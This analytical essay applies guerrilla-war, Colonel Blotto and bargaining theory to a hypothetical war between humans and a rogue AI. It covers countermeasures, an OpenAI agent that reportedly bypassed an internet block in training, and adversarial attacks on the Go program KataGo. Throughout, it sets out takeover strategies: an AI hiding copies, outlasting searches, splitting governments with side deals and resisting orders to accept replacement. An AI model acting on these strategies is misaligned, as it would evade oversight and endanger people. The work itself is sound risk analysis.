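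But the AI would have to make its promises believable. A country that accepted 45 would be trusting the AI to keep its word after human resistance had ended and the AI no longer needed anyone. If the ten countries saw this, they might value the promise at close to nothing and stay together. Whether they did would then depend on how much they trusted one another compared with the AI, and some governments trust their neighbours very little.

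### What companies and governments gave up in 2026

AI companies also have a free-riding problem. If one pauses, everyone is a little safer, but only that company falls behind. Even so, several pauses followed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic wrote in August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

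In September, an OpenAI agent bypassed a block on internet access during training. Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the affected training run and said it would pause other work in which its most capable models used tools. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the release of a new model planned for October. These decisions probably lost OpenAI money and time, and no law required them.

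They were also decisions about its own models, made after something had visibly gone wrong. Agreeing to hold back while a rival goes ahead is harder. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would now do so only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A company would act this way if it expected others to free-ride on its restraint. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate how fast it moves, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that they needed to set a pace.

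The American government was less willing. In late September, President Donald Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and then vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. On the day he made that vow, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it.

None of this shows how hard people would fight in a war. A government that refuses to slow down may care about human survival but not believe that AI threatens it, or may fear a rival country more. Those beliefs could change quickly after an open attack, so a capable AI would try not to look like an invader.

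### An AI that only has to survive

Against an AI in hiding, humans would be in the position of the United States in Vietnam, the reverse of the usual comparison. They would have the armies, the factories and the divided public, while the AI would be fighting for its existence. If it stayed quiet, most people would see little at stake in hunting it down. By Mack's reasoning, humans would then be more likely to tire first.

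Goldstein thinks even poorly coordinated AIs might together disrupt a government, much as guerrillas do. He compares AIs and humans to two ethnic groups fighting a civil war. He is especially concerned about states with weak political institutions, which are more prone to civil war. If AIs won in such a state, they could form a government and later fight other countries from its territory. They would then have a sanctuary with a border and perhaps an army, but their enemies could also locate and bomb it.

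Humans might first have trouble working out who was attacking them. *Infinite Potential*, from the research institute RAND, describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials advising the president after rogue AI agents launched a worldwide cyberattack. Correctly identifying the attacker emerged as a key need, because it would shape how other countries responded. If the evidence was unclear, officials might mistake the agents for a foreign government's hackers, retaliate against that government and start a war among humans, even if the AI had not lied to them.

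Once people recognized the threat, destroying the AI could hurt them badly. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three ways to fight an AI that has spread around the world and threatens a catastrophe. In principle, a single country could use any of them at short notice.

The least destructive option might be another AI. *How to kill a rogue AI* describes two versions of Vermeer's idea. "Digital vermin" would spread through networks and take computing power away from the rogue AI, while a "hunter-killer" would seek it out and attack it. Either would tie up computers that people need. A program good enough to chase a capable AI across the internet might also be hard to call back, so people could end up with two systems they did not control.

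Shutting down the internet would stop the AI's copies from communicating, but it would also cut off services people rely on. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), a summary of the RAND paper, the network is so widely distributed that a complete shutdown would be almost impossible without devastating economic damage. A partial shutdown would do less harm, but the AI could move to computers that were still online. Copies stored on disconnected computers could survive either kind of shutdown and start again when the internet came back.

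The most extreme option is to explode a nuclear weapon high above the Earth, producing an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a huge area. In 1962 an American test about 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out street lights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away, and damaged several satellites. One explosion would cover only part of the world, so attacking an AI that had spread everywhere would take several. People below could lose electricity, clean water and medical care. Deep News adds that such an attack could provoke nuclear retaliation.

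A country that used any of these weapons would also hurt people who had no say in the decision. They might blame the government that cut off their electricity more than the AI it was targeting. An AI could gain from this as guerrillas have gained from an army's reprisals, and it wouldn't need to attack anyone.

Even a gentler campaign would have to last. Suppose an AI has 1,000 hidden copies that double in number every month, and people find and delete 60 per cent of them each month after they double. The total falls by a fifth each month. After two years about five copies are left, and people would need another seven months to remove the last one. By then the AI would have done no visible harm for a long time, and voters might well ask why they were still paying for the search. If people relaxed at the two-year point and deleted only 40 per cent a month, the total would grow by a fifth each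 month, and the AI would be back to 1,000 copies within two and a half years.

People might not need to find every copy, though. The Conficker worm, a malicious program that appeared in 2008, infected millions of computers and was still turning up on neglected machines more than ten years later. Few people regard this as a defeat, because security updates made the worm mostly harmless and it could not invent new ways to spread. A capable AI could find new ways, so people would have to keep its copies short of money, computers and helpers for as long as any survived.

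Waiting would not always help the AI. A guerrilla army that outlasts an occupier gets its country back, but an AI that has survived on a few stolen computers still controls almost nothing. While it waited, people could repair the weaknesses it relied on and build newer AIs to help look for it. If the newer AIs stayed under human control, an AI that was far ahead when it went into hiding might be out of date when it came out, but if they did not, it might find allies among them.

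## Whether a less capable planner can choose the terms

Both sides could use a long wait to change how they fight. In the past, strong sides often failed to change even while they were losing, which let weaker opponents keep choosing the terms. Arreguín-Toft's 2001 article opens with the 1974 boxing match between George Foreman, the hardest hitter of his generation, and Muhammad Ali. Foreman had practised against nimble sparring partners, but Ali leaned back on the ropes, which absorbed much of the force of Foreman's punches. Foreman was worn out by the fifth round, and Ali knocked him out in the eighth. Both men badly wanted to win, so a difference in stakes cannot explain the result. Foreman had trained for a different kind of fight and kept to his plan after it stopped working.

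### Why strong armies did not switch

Arreguín-Toft thinks armies copy whatever has worked in their own part of the world, so the great powers prepared for tank battles while rebels elsewhere learned from Mao. When the great powers' armies fought guerrillas, three things kept them from changing their approach.

An army's equipment, forces and training fit together, so it can't quickly use them for something else. A tank division would need different vehicles, officers and skills to guard villages. Organisations also defend their habits. In 1970, RAND researcher Brian Jenkins reported that one senior American officer refused to let the army's institutions and traditions be destroyed just to win in Vietnam. Finally, a great power prepares for its most dangerous enemy. If Washington and Moscow each expected the decisive war to be against the other in central Europe, they were right to build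 tanks, even though this left them badly prepared to fight guerrillas.

They also had no clear alternative to switch to. Milevski (2014) argues in *Asymmetry Is Strategy, Strategy Is Asymmetry* that guerrillas present no single set of targets, so their opponent has many possible plans and little idea which would work. He cites Harry Summers's count of up to 22 American objectives in the Vietnam War.

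### What an AI could change quickly

A capable AI would avoid much of this. It could send a new plan to thousands of copies within seconds, and none of them would have a career that depended on the old one. American soldiers usually served a year in Vietnam and then took home what they had learned, whereas an AI could pass one copy's experience to all the others. With enough computers, it could also assign some copies to watch a rival while others fought humans.

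All three limits could still affect a capable AI. It could change its plans in seconds, but power stations, chip factories and robots take months or years to build. If it had put its resources into a few large data centres, it could not quickly disperse them. It might also have prepared for the wrong enemy, for example by defending itself against a rival AI's hacking but neglecting physical sabotage by people.

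An AI's copies would share the habits it learned in training, including any blind spots, whereas an army of a million people might include someone who saw what the others missed. The AI could retrain itself, but it would first have to notice that something was wrong. It would also need to be confident that the retrained version would keep its goals, a problem people also face when they train AI. If it was hiding on a few stolen computers, it might not have the computing power to retrain.

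### A weak program that beat a strong one

Shared blind spots are the best reason to think that a worse planner could beat a better one. One example comes from Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by playing against itself. They trained a second program entirely on games against frozen copies of KataGo. When this attacker planned ahead, it used KataGo's own neural network to predict KataGo's replies, so the weaker player was the one that could predict its opponent.

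The attacker first learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games this way, but only when KataGo did not look ahead. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a simple rule about when to pass, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

They trained another attacker against the repaired program. It learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. For most of the game KataGo typically put its own chance of winning above 99 per cent, and it often noticed the danger only one move before the capture. The new attacker also beat the original KataGo, without the rule about passing:

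| Positions KataGo examined before each move | Games | Attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the current one | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it examines 4,096 positions. Examining ten million takes more than an hour a move on good home computers. Examining more positions helped KataGo, but it still lost most of the games.

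The attacker is a very poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it. It succeeded only because it had found a specific weakness in KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned to exploit the same weakness by studying the attacker's games. He then won more than 90 per cent of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without a computer's help. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones, a lead that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the same method against several other leading programs.

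However, people had been playing and studying KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had found the weakness. People learned it only after another program found it. Humans facing a capable AI might likewise need trustworthy AIs to look for its weaknesses.

### What retraining achieved

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, changed its training so that 0.08 per cent of its practice games began from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the old attacker won none of 50 games against a version that examined 32 positions a move. Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker more training. It used a slightly different ring to win 47 per cent of 400 games against the improved KataGo, which examined 4,096 positions a move.

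Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was Wu's retraining, which by 2024 included positions from newer attacks. A newly trained attacker still won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions a move. Another attacker exploited a different weakness in the December 2023 version. It got KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped KataGo from capturing in return. This attack won 91 per cent of games when KataGo examined 512 positions a move, but worked less well when KataGo looked further ahead. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, Pelrine learned to use this attack too.

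For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. The final KataGo could beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds, but the last attacker still won 42 per cent of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions a move. Deeper search almost completely stopped a new attacker, which was trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing power spent on this KataGo. It won 81 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions a move, but only 4 per cent at 4,096.

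The third defence was to build a strong Go program with a different kind of neural network. The program lost 78 per cent of its games to an attacker that used rings. Tseng and colleagues think the likely cause is self-play, because a program that plays only against opponents like itself may never learn to deal with an unfamiliar one.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance favours attackers, but this depends on which side trains last. In their nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop them. The Go program KataGo kept losing partly because the researchers froze it before each new attacker began to practise. It could not work out why it was losing, refuse to play or change the rules. A capable AI might lose a power station to a similar trick, but it would probably investigate before losing another. The researchers suggest that a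 program able to update itself during play might resist better.

The attackers also lost many practice games before they found a strategy that worked. In a takeover, humans would need to practise without losing anything that mattered. If the AI was an escaped copy of a company's model, the company might still have the original, and researchers could rehearse against it millions of times. The AI could not copy its human opponents in the same way. But the original would become less like the escaped copy as the copy learned new things, and the original might behave differently if it recognised the rehearsal.

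### Starting with more material

People who had no such trick could still rely on having more resources than an early AI. Games in which a chess engine starts without some of its pieces show how much material it can take to make up for worse planning. Players usually count a pawn as 1 point, a knight as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest engines, has versions trained for games it starts with fewer pieces.

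VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* reports three matches in which grandmasters had an extra knight. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* gives the results for Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world. Each player has perhaps 10 to 30 minutes in a rapid game, a few minutes in blitz and about one minute in bullet.

| Human player | Leela began without a | Speed | Human's result |
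|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara | Knight (ordinary version) | Rapid and blitz | Won 7–3 |
| Awonder Liang | Knight | Rapid and blitz | Lost 4.5–9.5 |
| Joel Benjamin | Knight | An hour, plus 30 seconds a move | Won 4.5–3.5 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | Blitz | Lost 2–14 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | Blitz | Lost 4.5–9.5 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Queen | Bullet | Drew |

McShane (2025) notes in *Man and machine* that Nakamura's two points out of 16 against a top engine would be an achievement in an ordinary match, but he had an extra knight in every game. Benjamin, who was 60 and ranked far below Nakamura, won with the same advantage, partly because he could think for several minutes about a difficult move while Leela always replied at once. Leela Chess Zero (2025) concluded from Liang's defeat that even strong players need longer games to stay competitive.

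Training also reduced the value of an extra knight. Navara beat the ordinary version in March 2024, but by January 2025 the special version had beaten Liang, and other grandmasters had failed to beat it in blitz. Larger advantages are becoming less safe as well. In November 2025, 19 strong players in Jerusalem played the engine with 90 minutes a side, mostly with an extra rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) says the result suggests that a master with an extra rook can no longer be sure of beating a superhuman engine, even in slow games. In an online blitz challenge described by Leela Chess Zero (2026), players had bigger advantages than a knight, but only the winner, Xiong, made at least an even score. He said it had helped that he had already played many games against a version without its queen.

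The best recent result for humans comes from Go. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one, starting each game with two extra stones, worth about 18 points. Some analysts had thought even a top player might need six. Shin had studied KataGo for months, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Accounts of the match describe ordinary strong play rather than anything like the ring trick.

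The rules also gave Shin much more time to think. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that he had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating during his turns. Even so, the match was close. He lost the first game, although computer estimates had put his chance of winning at 99 per cent before the first move. Those estimates assume that both players will play equally well from then on, so they overstate how safe a lead is against a better planner. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* adds that he had never beaten a similarly strong program in practice games with two extra stones. After winning the match, he said he still wasn't confident that he could win consistently.

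In the second game, Shin steered KataGo into a well-known opening sequence of more than 50 moves, which settled about a quarter of the board. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* says this left less room for complications later. Benjamin similarly locked the pawns together in his first two wins, which left Leela fewer good plans. Both men were worse planners than their opponents but had a lead in material, which they protected by simplifying the game.

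Humans could do the same against an early AI. They might keep power stations off the internet, or require two people to approve important changes in person after a day's delay. Such rules would slow useful work, but they would also give humans time to consider decisions that an AI could make in seconds.

### How the world differs from a board

Shin could not unplug KataGo during a game, but humans could cut the power to a rebellious AI if they could reach the right switches. The AI could change the terms too, by copying itself, hiring people or designing a weapon nobody had planned for. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, but its players always know which moves are legal, whereas nobody has a complete list of the moves available in a war.

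AISafety.info argues that better planning matters most when the range of strategies to search is large and complicated, because it has more room for surprisingly effective ones. That is a good reason to expect an AI's advantage to be larger in the world than on a board. But a larger range also leaves more situations that the AI's training did not cover. KataGo had an obvious weakness even after an enormous number of practice games at one narrow task, so an AI acting in the whole world would probably have weaknesses too. Humans might not find them in time.

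Players in a board game also take turns, while in a war one side may act much faster. Milevski repeats a comparison by Fridolin von Senger und Etterlin, a German general who fought in Italy while the Allies controlled the air. Senger said it was like playing chess against someone who could make three moves for each of his. He understood what the Allied aircraft were doing but could not stop them. Humans who had correctly guessed an AI's plan might have the same problem if it could act before they had decided what to do.

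Milevski doubts that choosing irregular methods is enough to win. Guerrillas can stop a stronger enemy from controlling a war, but they can't control it themselves and must wait for the enemy to give up. He notes that Mao, Giap and Che Guevara all expected guerrillas to fight more like a regular army eventually, because only then could they take power. T. E. Lawrence didn't expect this of his guerrillas, but he had a British army fighting beside him. By this reasoning, humans who had lost control to an AI might keep it from ruling securely for years and still need a stronger way to remove it.

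### Adding fronts

A side with less material can also change the terms by making its opponent defend more places. In a Colonel Blotto game, which the mathematician Émile Borel posed in 1921, two commanders secretly divide their forces among several fronts, and whoever sends more forces to a front wins it.

Suppose the stronger side has 50 units, the weaker side has 10, and the stronger side wins ties. With five fronts, the stronger side can put 10 units on each and never lose a front. It would need 60 units to do the same with six.

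The weaker side can benefit from this without knowing where the gaps are. It picks two of the n fronts at random and divides its 10 units between them at a random point, so that its force on each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. If the stronger side has y units on a particular front, and y is no more than 10, the weaker side wins there with probability

(2 ÷ n) × (1 − y ÷ 10)

Adding this up over all the fronts, on which the stronger side has 50 units in total, gives

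average number of fronts won = 2 × (n − 5) ÷ n

The stronger side cannot lower this number by moving its units around, because only their total matters. Putting more than 10 units on one front would waste some of them. With more than ten fronts, the weaker side can do better by spreading its force over more than two of them.

| Fronts | Fronts the weaker side wins on average | Share of all fronts |
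|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 6 | 0.33 | 5.6% |
| 8 | 0.75 | 9.4% |
| 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 20 | 2 | 10% |

The economist Brian Roberson solved the general game in 2006. His solution implies that the weaker side's share stops growing at half the ratio of the two forces, which is 10 per cent here. He, Dan Kovenock and Michael Mauboussin then studied a version in which either side can add fronts before the fighting starts. They found in *Asymmetric Conflicts with Endogenous Dimensionality* (2010) that the weaker side adds fronts if the gap in resources is large enough, and that the stronger side never does.

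The value of a few extra fronts depends on how many each side needs to win. If the weaker side has to win most of ten fronts, it has no chance, because the stronger side can put 5 units on each and lose at most one front. If the weaker side needs only one front, it has at least an even chance. People might need to break only one link in the supply chain of an AI that still depended on them. But an AI hiding from people who were trying to destroy it would need only one safe computer, while they would have to search everywhere.

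An early AI would also have fewer material resources than humanity, so it might be the side that adds fronts. It could attack a bank, start a rumour and bribe an official on the same day, and leave governments to work out which of these mattered.

The model also assumes that a unit sent to one front is unavailable to the others. This is true of soldiers and robots but less so of software. Once an AI had written a program to guard one computer, it could copy the program to a million others at little extra expense. If the stronger side in the example could put 10 units on every new front without taking any from the others, the weaker side would gain nothing by adding fronts. Humans would therefore do better to add fronts that needed guards, spare parts or repair crews.

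A side with less material gains by spreading its opponent across many fronts, which conflicts with the lesson from Go and chess that a worse planner gains by keeping things simple. Humans who were behind in both ways would have trouble following both pieces of advice, because ten fronts are harder to manage than two and the AI might manage them better.

### An opponent that can guess

Arreguín-Toft writes that "every strategy has an ideal counterstrategy", so a side that can predict its opponent's strategy greatly improves its chances. In his data, the weak side won 23.2 per cent of wars in which both sides used the same approach and 63.6 per cent of those in which their approaches differed. Suppose these rates held whichever approaches the two sides chose. A strong side that always predicted correctly would match the weak side's approach every time and hold it to 23.2 per cent. If the weak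 side tossed a coin to choose its approach, the strong side could only guess, and the weak side would win about 43 per cent.

Choosing a strategy at random helps the weak side only until the strong side sees what it is doing. Past armies were slow to change even when they could see they were fighting guerrillas, so a weak side could benefit from its choice for years. An AI that could switch within days would have little need to predict the choice. Randomising would help most with attacks that ended before the AI could respond.

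Blotto has a similar weakness. With ten fronts, the weaker side's random method wins one front on average. If the stronger side learned which two fronts the weaker side had picked, it could put 10 units on each of them and win every front. If it learned this half the time, the weaker side's average would fall to half a front.

People are bad at inventing random choices, but they can roll dice, and an AI can't predict a fair die however intelligent it is. They would have more trouble keeping the result secret. If a thousand people had to know where to go, the AI might read one of their messages or notice them buying supplies. Small groups could each roll their own dice at the last moment, which would leave less to intercept but make it harder for the groups to act together.

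Randomising also means passing up the best plan much of the time. Suppose saboteurs can attack one of two targets and the AI can fully protect only one. If unprotected, the first target would fall to 60 per cent of attacks and the second to 30 per cent. If the saboteurs always chose the first, the AI would protect it and they would always fail. Their best method is to choose at random, attacking the first target only a third of the time, which gives them a 20 per cent chance of success whichever target the AI protects. That is far below the 60 per cent they could expect against an opponent that did not anticipate the attack.

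They also have to know both targets and their chances at each. In a real conflict, people would not know all their options, and the AI might have closed off some of them before people chose at random. Even in poker, where players hide their cards and can vary their play at random, a program has beaten professionals, as Tseng and colleagues mention. To randomise well, a player must work out how often to choose each option, and the program did that better than the professionals.

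## Why winning a war is not the same as deterring one

Deterrence depends on what the attacker believes before it attacks, so a secret plan can't deter anyone. But a plan for surprising a better planner works only while it stays secret. Whenever a weak side has outlasted a stronger attacker, its resolve had already failed to prevent the attack. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, for example, and Afghans went on to fight it for nine years. The United States went to war in Vietnam, where Hanoi turned out to have extraordinary resolve.

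If humans won a war against an AI but lost the same share of their population as the Vietnamese communists did, more than 200 million people would die. Deterring the war would prevent those deaths.

### What the record of wars leaves out

The record also understates how often weak sides deter attacks, because a deterred attack leaves no war for researchers to count. Germany drew up plans to invade Switzerland in 1940 and never used them. The Swiss army may have put Hitler off, but he also had other priorities, and Swiss banks and railways were useful to him. Researchers have trouble identifying successes because they have to infer what a would-be attacker intended, and Lebow and Stein (1990) criticise two prominent studies of deterrence on these grounds.

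An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose strong states are considering attacking 200 weak states, 100 of them resolute. The resolute states would win 60 per cent of their wars and the others 10 per cent. Attackers leave alone any state they recognise as resolute.

| How often attackers recognise a resolute state | Wars | Weak-side wins | Weak side's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 200 | 70 | 35% |
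| Half the time | 150 | 40 | 27% |
| Always | 100 | 10 | 10% |

Resolve prevents the most wars in the bottom row, where it would seem least useful to a historian counting victories. The win rates in Arreguín-Toft's data therefore can't show how well resolve deters. Part of the rise in weak-side wins since 1800 could even be due to strong states becoming worse at choosing their opponents.

This partly supports the hopeful argument about AI, since resolve may have prevented many attacks that nobody recorded. But it also makes past victories a worse guide to how humans would do in a war. Many of those victories began with an attacker's mistake, and an AI that predicted better would make fewer mistakes. If it attacked only when its chance of success was above its threshold, the takeover attempts that happened would tend to be the ones humans were least able to defeat.

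Years without a challenge from the AI would not prove that deterrence was working. The AI might be deterred, content with what it had, or waiting until it was stronger, and people might see the same behaviour in all three cases.

### Why resolve is hard to show

War destroys things that both sides value, so they should be able to find a deal that leaves each better off than fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why they sometimes fail. In his example, two sides are dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each side on average, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. In general, if the prize counts as 1, the first side wins with probability p, and war would cost the two sides a and b, both prefer peace when the first side's share is between

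p − a and p + b

Fearon measures the costs of war relative to how much each side values the prize. A side that cares more therefore has lower relative costs and will insist on a larger share.

War becomes possible when the attacker doesn't know how much war would cost the defender. Suppose the odds and the attacker's cost are the same as before, and the attacker makes one demand that the defender must accept or fight. A resolute defender, for whom war costs 5, expects 45 from fighting and will give up at most 55. A reluctant defender, for whom war costs 40, expects 10 and will give up at most 90.

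An attacker that demands 55 gets it from either a reluctant or a resolute defender. If it demands 90, a reluctant defender gives in but a resolute one fights, and a war is worth only 30 to the attacker. An attacker that sees a 40 per cent chance of facing a resolute defender expects an average of 66 from demanding 90, so it takes the risk. It would settle for 55 only if it put that chance above 58 per cent. A resolute defender therefore has to fight even though both sides agree about who would probably win.

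The defender can't prevent this by saying it is resolute, because a reluctant defender would say the same. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but German leaders had already decided to treat such warnings as bluster. Three days earlier, Germany's foreign secretary had written to his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

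To convince an opponent that it is determined to fight, a side has to do something that a less determined side would avoid. Fearon's examples include mobilising troops, building weapons, and making public commitments that leaders would be punished for breaking. Mobilising is convincing partly because it makes war more likely, and a reluctant side is less willing to take that risk. A side trying to deter a war may therefore have to increase the risk of one.

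Humans could shut down large data centres for a few days each year to show an AI that they were willing to live without it. Companies would lose money and hospitals might have to postpone operations, so a government that did not take the danger seriously would be unlikely to do it. But each drill would also show the AI how people planned to shut it down.

Japan had a similar problem before it attacked Russia in 1904. Most historians think Japan would have accepted a compromise, but Russian leaders were almost certain they would win a war and refused to make real concessions. Japan's chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe boasts about the army, and revealing the plan of attack would have made it less likely to work. Humans with a hidden way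 to disable an AI would also have to choose between revealing it to deter the AI and keeping it secret for a war.

Fearon adds that a small nation may fight a war it expects to lose so that others will think it hard to subdue. Humanity could not expect to benefit from such a reputation after losing to an AI, so it would have to build one earlier by responding firmly to smaller attacks.

### Why weak states refuse strong ones

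Powerful states often fail to get what they want by threatening much weaker ones. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) studies compellent threats, which demand that the target do something, such as hand over territory. A state that gives in may look easy to push around, and so invite further demands. A challenger that understood this could ask for less or offer something in return. But Sechser argues that military strength makes challengers more likely to underestimate how much giving in would hurt the target's reputation, so they offer too little.

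Sechser illustrates the argument with Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted a naval base, several islands and land near Leningrad to protect the city from Germany. His negotiators tried to find out how far the Finns would go by pointing at a map and asking, "would you perhaps give up this island?" The Finns realised the question's purpose and refused to cooperate. In his later chapter *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Sechser writes that Stalin hardly reduced his demands because he thought Finland would not dare to fight. Finnish resolve inflicted heavy losses on the Soviets, with perhaps 127,000 soldiers killed, but it did not prevent the invasion, and Finland ended up giving up more land than Stalin had originally demanded.

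One crisis can illustrate a theory but hardly test it. In *Militarized Compellent Threats*, Sechser compiled 210 such threats made between 1918 and 2001, and counted a threat as successful only if the target did everything the challenger demanded.

| Challenger | Threats | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36% |
| Spent less | 47 | 60% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target did not | 33 | 18% |
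| Had no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 46% |

A critic on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva objects that such results would make military weakness "a key asset in coercive diplomacy", which he finds implausible. Sechser acknowledges that these are simple comparisons, and the states involved chose whom to threaten. A weak state probably threatens a stronger one only when it has good reason to expect success, whereas a strong state can take more risks. The table shows that weak states often refuse strong states' demands, but it doesn't show that challengers would do better with smaller armies.

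Sechser's later chapter offers another explanation. A more powerful challenger tends to demand more, which makes refusal more likely. But a challenger demands less from a target it knows to be resolute, and the target is then more likely to accept. In the example above, an attacker that knew the defender was resolute would demand 55 and get it without a war. Visible resolve therefore protects a weak side partly by reducing what the strong side demands.

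People would have similar reasons to refuse a capable AI. If they gave it one data centre, it might conclude that they would give it another. Even if it offered to pay them, they would have to believe that it would not demand more. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that greater power makes a state's threats more believable and its promises of restraint less so. The stronger an AI became, the more reason people would have to refuse even a small demand. Like Finland, they might still face an opponent that could take by force what they had refused to give.

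### Three ways a bargain with an AI could fail

Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AI and finds three likely causes of war: information failures, shifts in power and missing focal points.

Goldstein's "information failures" are mostly disagreements about who would win. If each side in Fearon's example were sure of victory, each would expect $80 from fighting, and no division of $100 could satisfy both. Nobody has fought a war against AIs, so neither side could learn from earlier ones. A score on a multiple-choice test of AI ability doesn't translate into a chance of victory. Germs and poison gas might not harm an AI, and its best weapons might be ones that people had never seen. Goldstein also expects many people to be overconfident, because they will assume that AIs can never be more than obedient tools and so see no need to bargain.

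Hidden strength is a harder problem to solve than hidden resolve. In the example with the resolute and reluctant defenders, both sides know the odds, so a mediator could propose an even split, which would give everyone more than a war would. If strength is hidden, Baliga and Sjöström explain, the strong will insist on a larger share and the weak will pretend to be strong. The only way to discourage this is to attach some risk of war to claims of strength, so no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace.

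A shift in power can cause war even if neither side hides anything. Suppose humans and an AI must divide a prize worth 100 this year and another worth 100 next year. Humans would have an 80 per cent chance of winning a war now, but only a 20 per cent chance next year. A war now would settle who gets both prizes, and each side loses 20 in any war. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.8 × 200 − 20, or 140, to humans. If they wait, a war next year would be worth 0.2 × 100 − 20, or nothing, so the AI could keep all of next year's prize. Humans would do better to attack now even if the AI gave them all of this year's prize.

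The AI would promise people 150 of the 200, because a war now would be worth only 20 to it. But it would have to deliver 50 of that next year, when nothing would force it to. If the human chance of winning fell only to 70 per cent, people could still insist on 50 next year, and the two sides could keep the peace. Powell (2006) likewise finds that bargaining may break down when shifts in power are large and rapid.

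Goldstein gives three reasons to expect such shifts. AI improves fairly predictably as developers use more data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AIs may help to build better AIs. Some of the most important bargains would also shift power. An AI that was allowed to improve itself a little would be stronger in the next negotiation, and one that accepted an off-switch would be weaker. In the example, the shift leads humans to attack, and an AI that expected this might strike first. More human resolve would not help here, because it would make people readier to attack while they still could, which might provoke the AI instead of deterring it.

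The third cause, a lack of focal points, affects how far a war spreads once it has begun. A focal point is a stopping place that both sides recognise without discussing it, such as a coastline or the difference between conventional and nuclear weapons. Enemies have sometimes spared each other's cities because each had cities to lose. An AI might have no cities or civilians, and its data centres might be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AIs a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, or publishing a list that matches each human city with a group of computers that people would destroy if the AI attacked that city. The threat would do little to deter an AI that kept copies of itself elsewhere.

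Fearon's formula suggests why Goldstein does not apply such models to an AI that is vastly stronger than humans. Suppose an AI has a 99 per cent chance of winning a war over a prize worth 100, and would lose 1 by fighting. It expects 98 from war, so it will never leave humans more than 2. The formula also shows the limits of resolve. Even if people cared so much about the prize that their losses from war counted for nothing beside it, they would refuse only a share below 1, the value of their 1 per cent chance of winning. To get more, they would have to turn their resolve into a better chance of victory or heavier losses for the AI.

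### Whether an AI would see resolve or division

An AI that read people well could remove one cause of war, which is uncertainty about how willing the other side is to fight. In the example with the hidden defender, it would demand 55 from resolute people and 90 from reluctant ones, and neither group would fight. Resolute people would no longer need dangerous gestures to prove their resolve, but reluctant people would lose the protection of being mistaken for resolute ones.

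A capable AI would probably see the divisions among humans, including which governments and companies would accept a separate deal. Most people would hate to lose control of their future, but an AI would be deterred only by what they would do about it. As long as many of them doubted that a takeover was possible, the AI might correctly judge them much less willing to fight than their stake would suggest.

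However, some of their resolve might not exist until they are attacked. In *Putin is discovering that overwhelming military power can be a curse* (2022), Sechser writes that Finland's determined defence surprised even the Finns, and he compares it with Ukraine's resistance to the Russian invasion of 2022. In 1941 most Americans opposed declaring war, but after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, only one member of Congress voted against it. An AI that judged people by their peacetime messages might underestimate them, as Stalin underestimated the Finns, but one that knew more history would avoid an obvious attack. Reading people well might therefore make an AI less likely to start a war while helping it to take control without one.

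People would not understand the AI as well as it understood them. Goldstein notes that developers can't reliably work out how their systems will pursue a goal. When humans made the demands, for example by ordering an AI to accept replacement, they would be the ones taking a risk without knowing how determined their opponent was.

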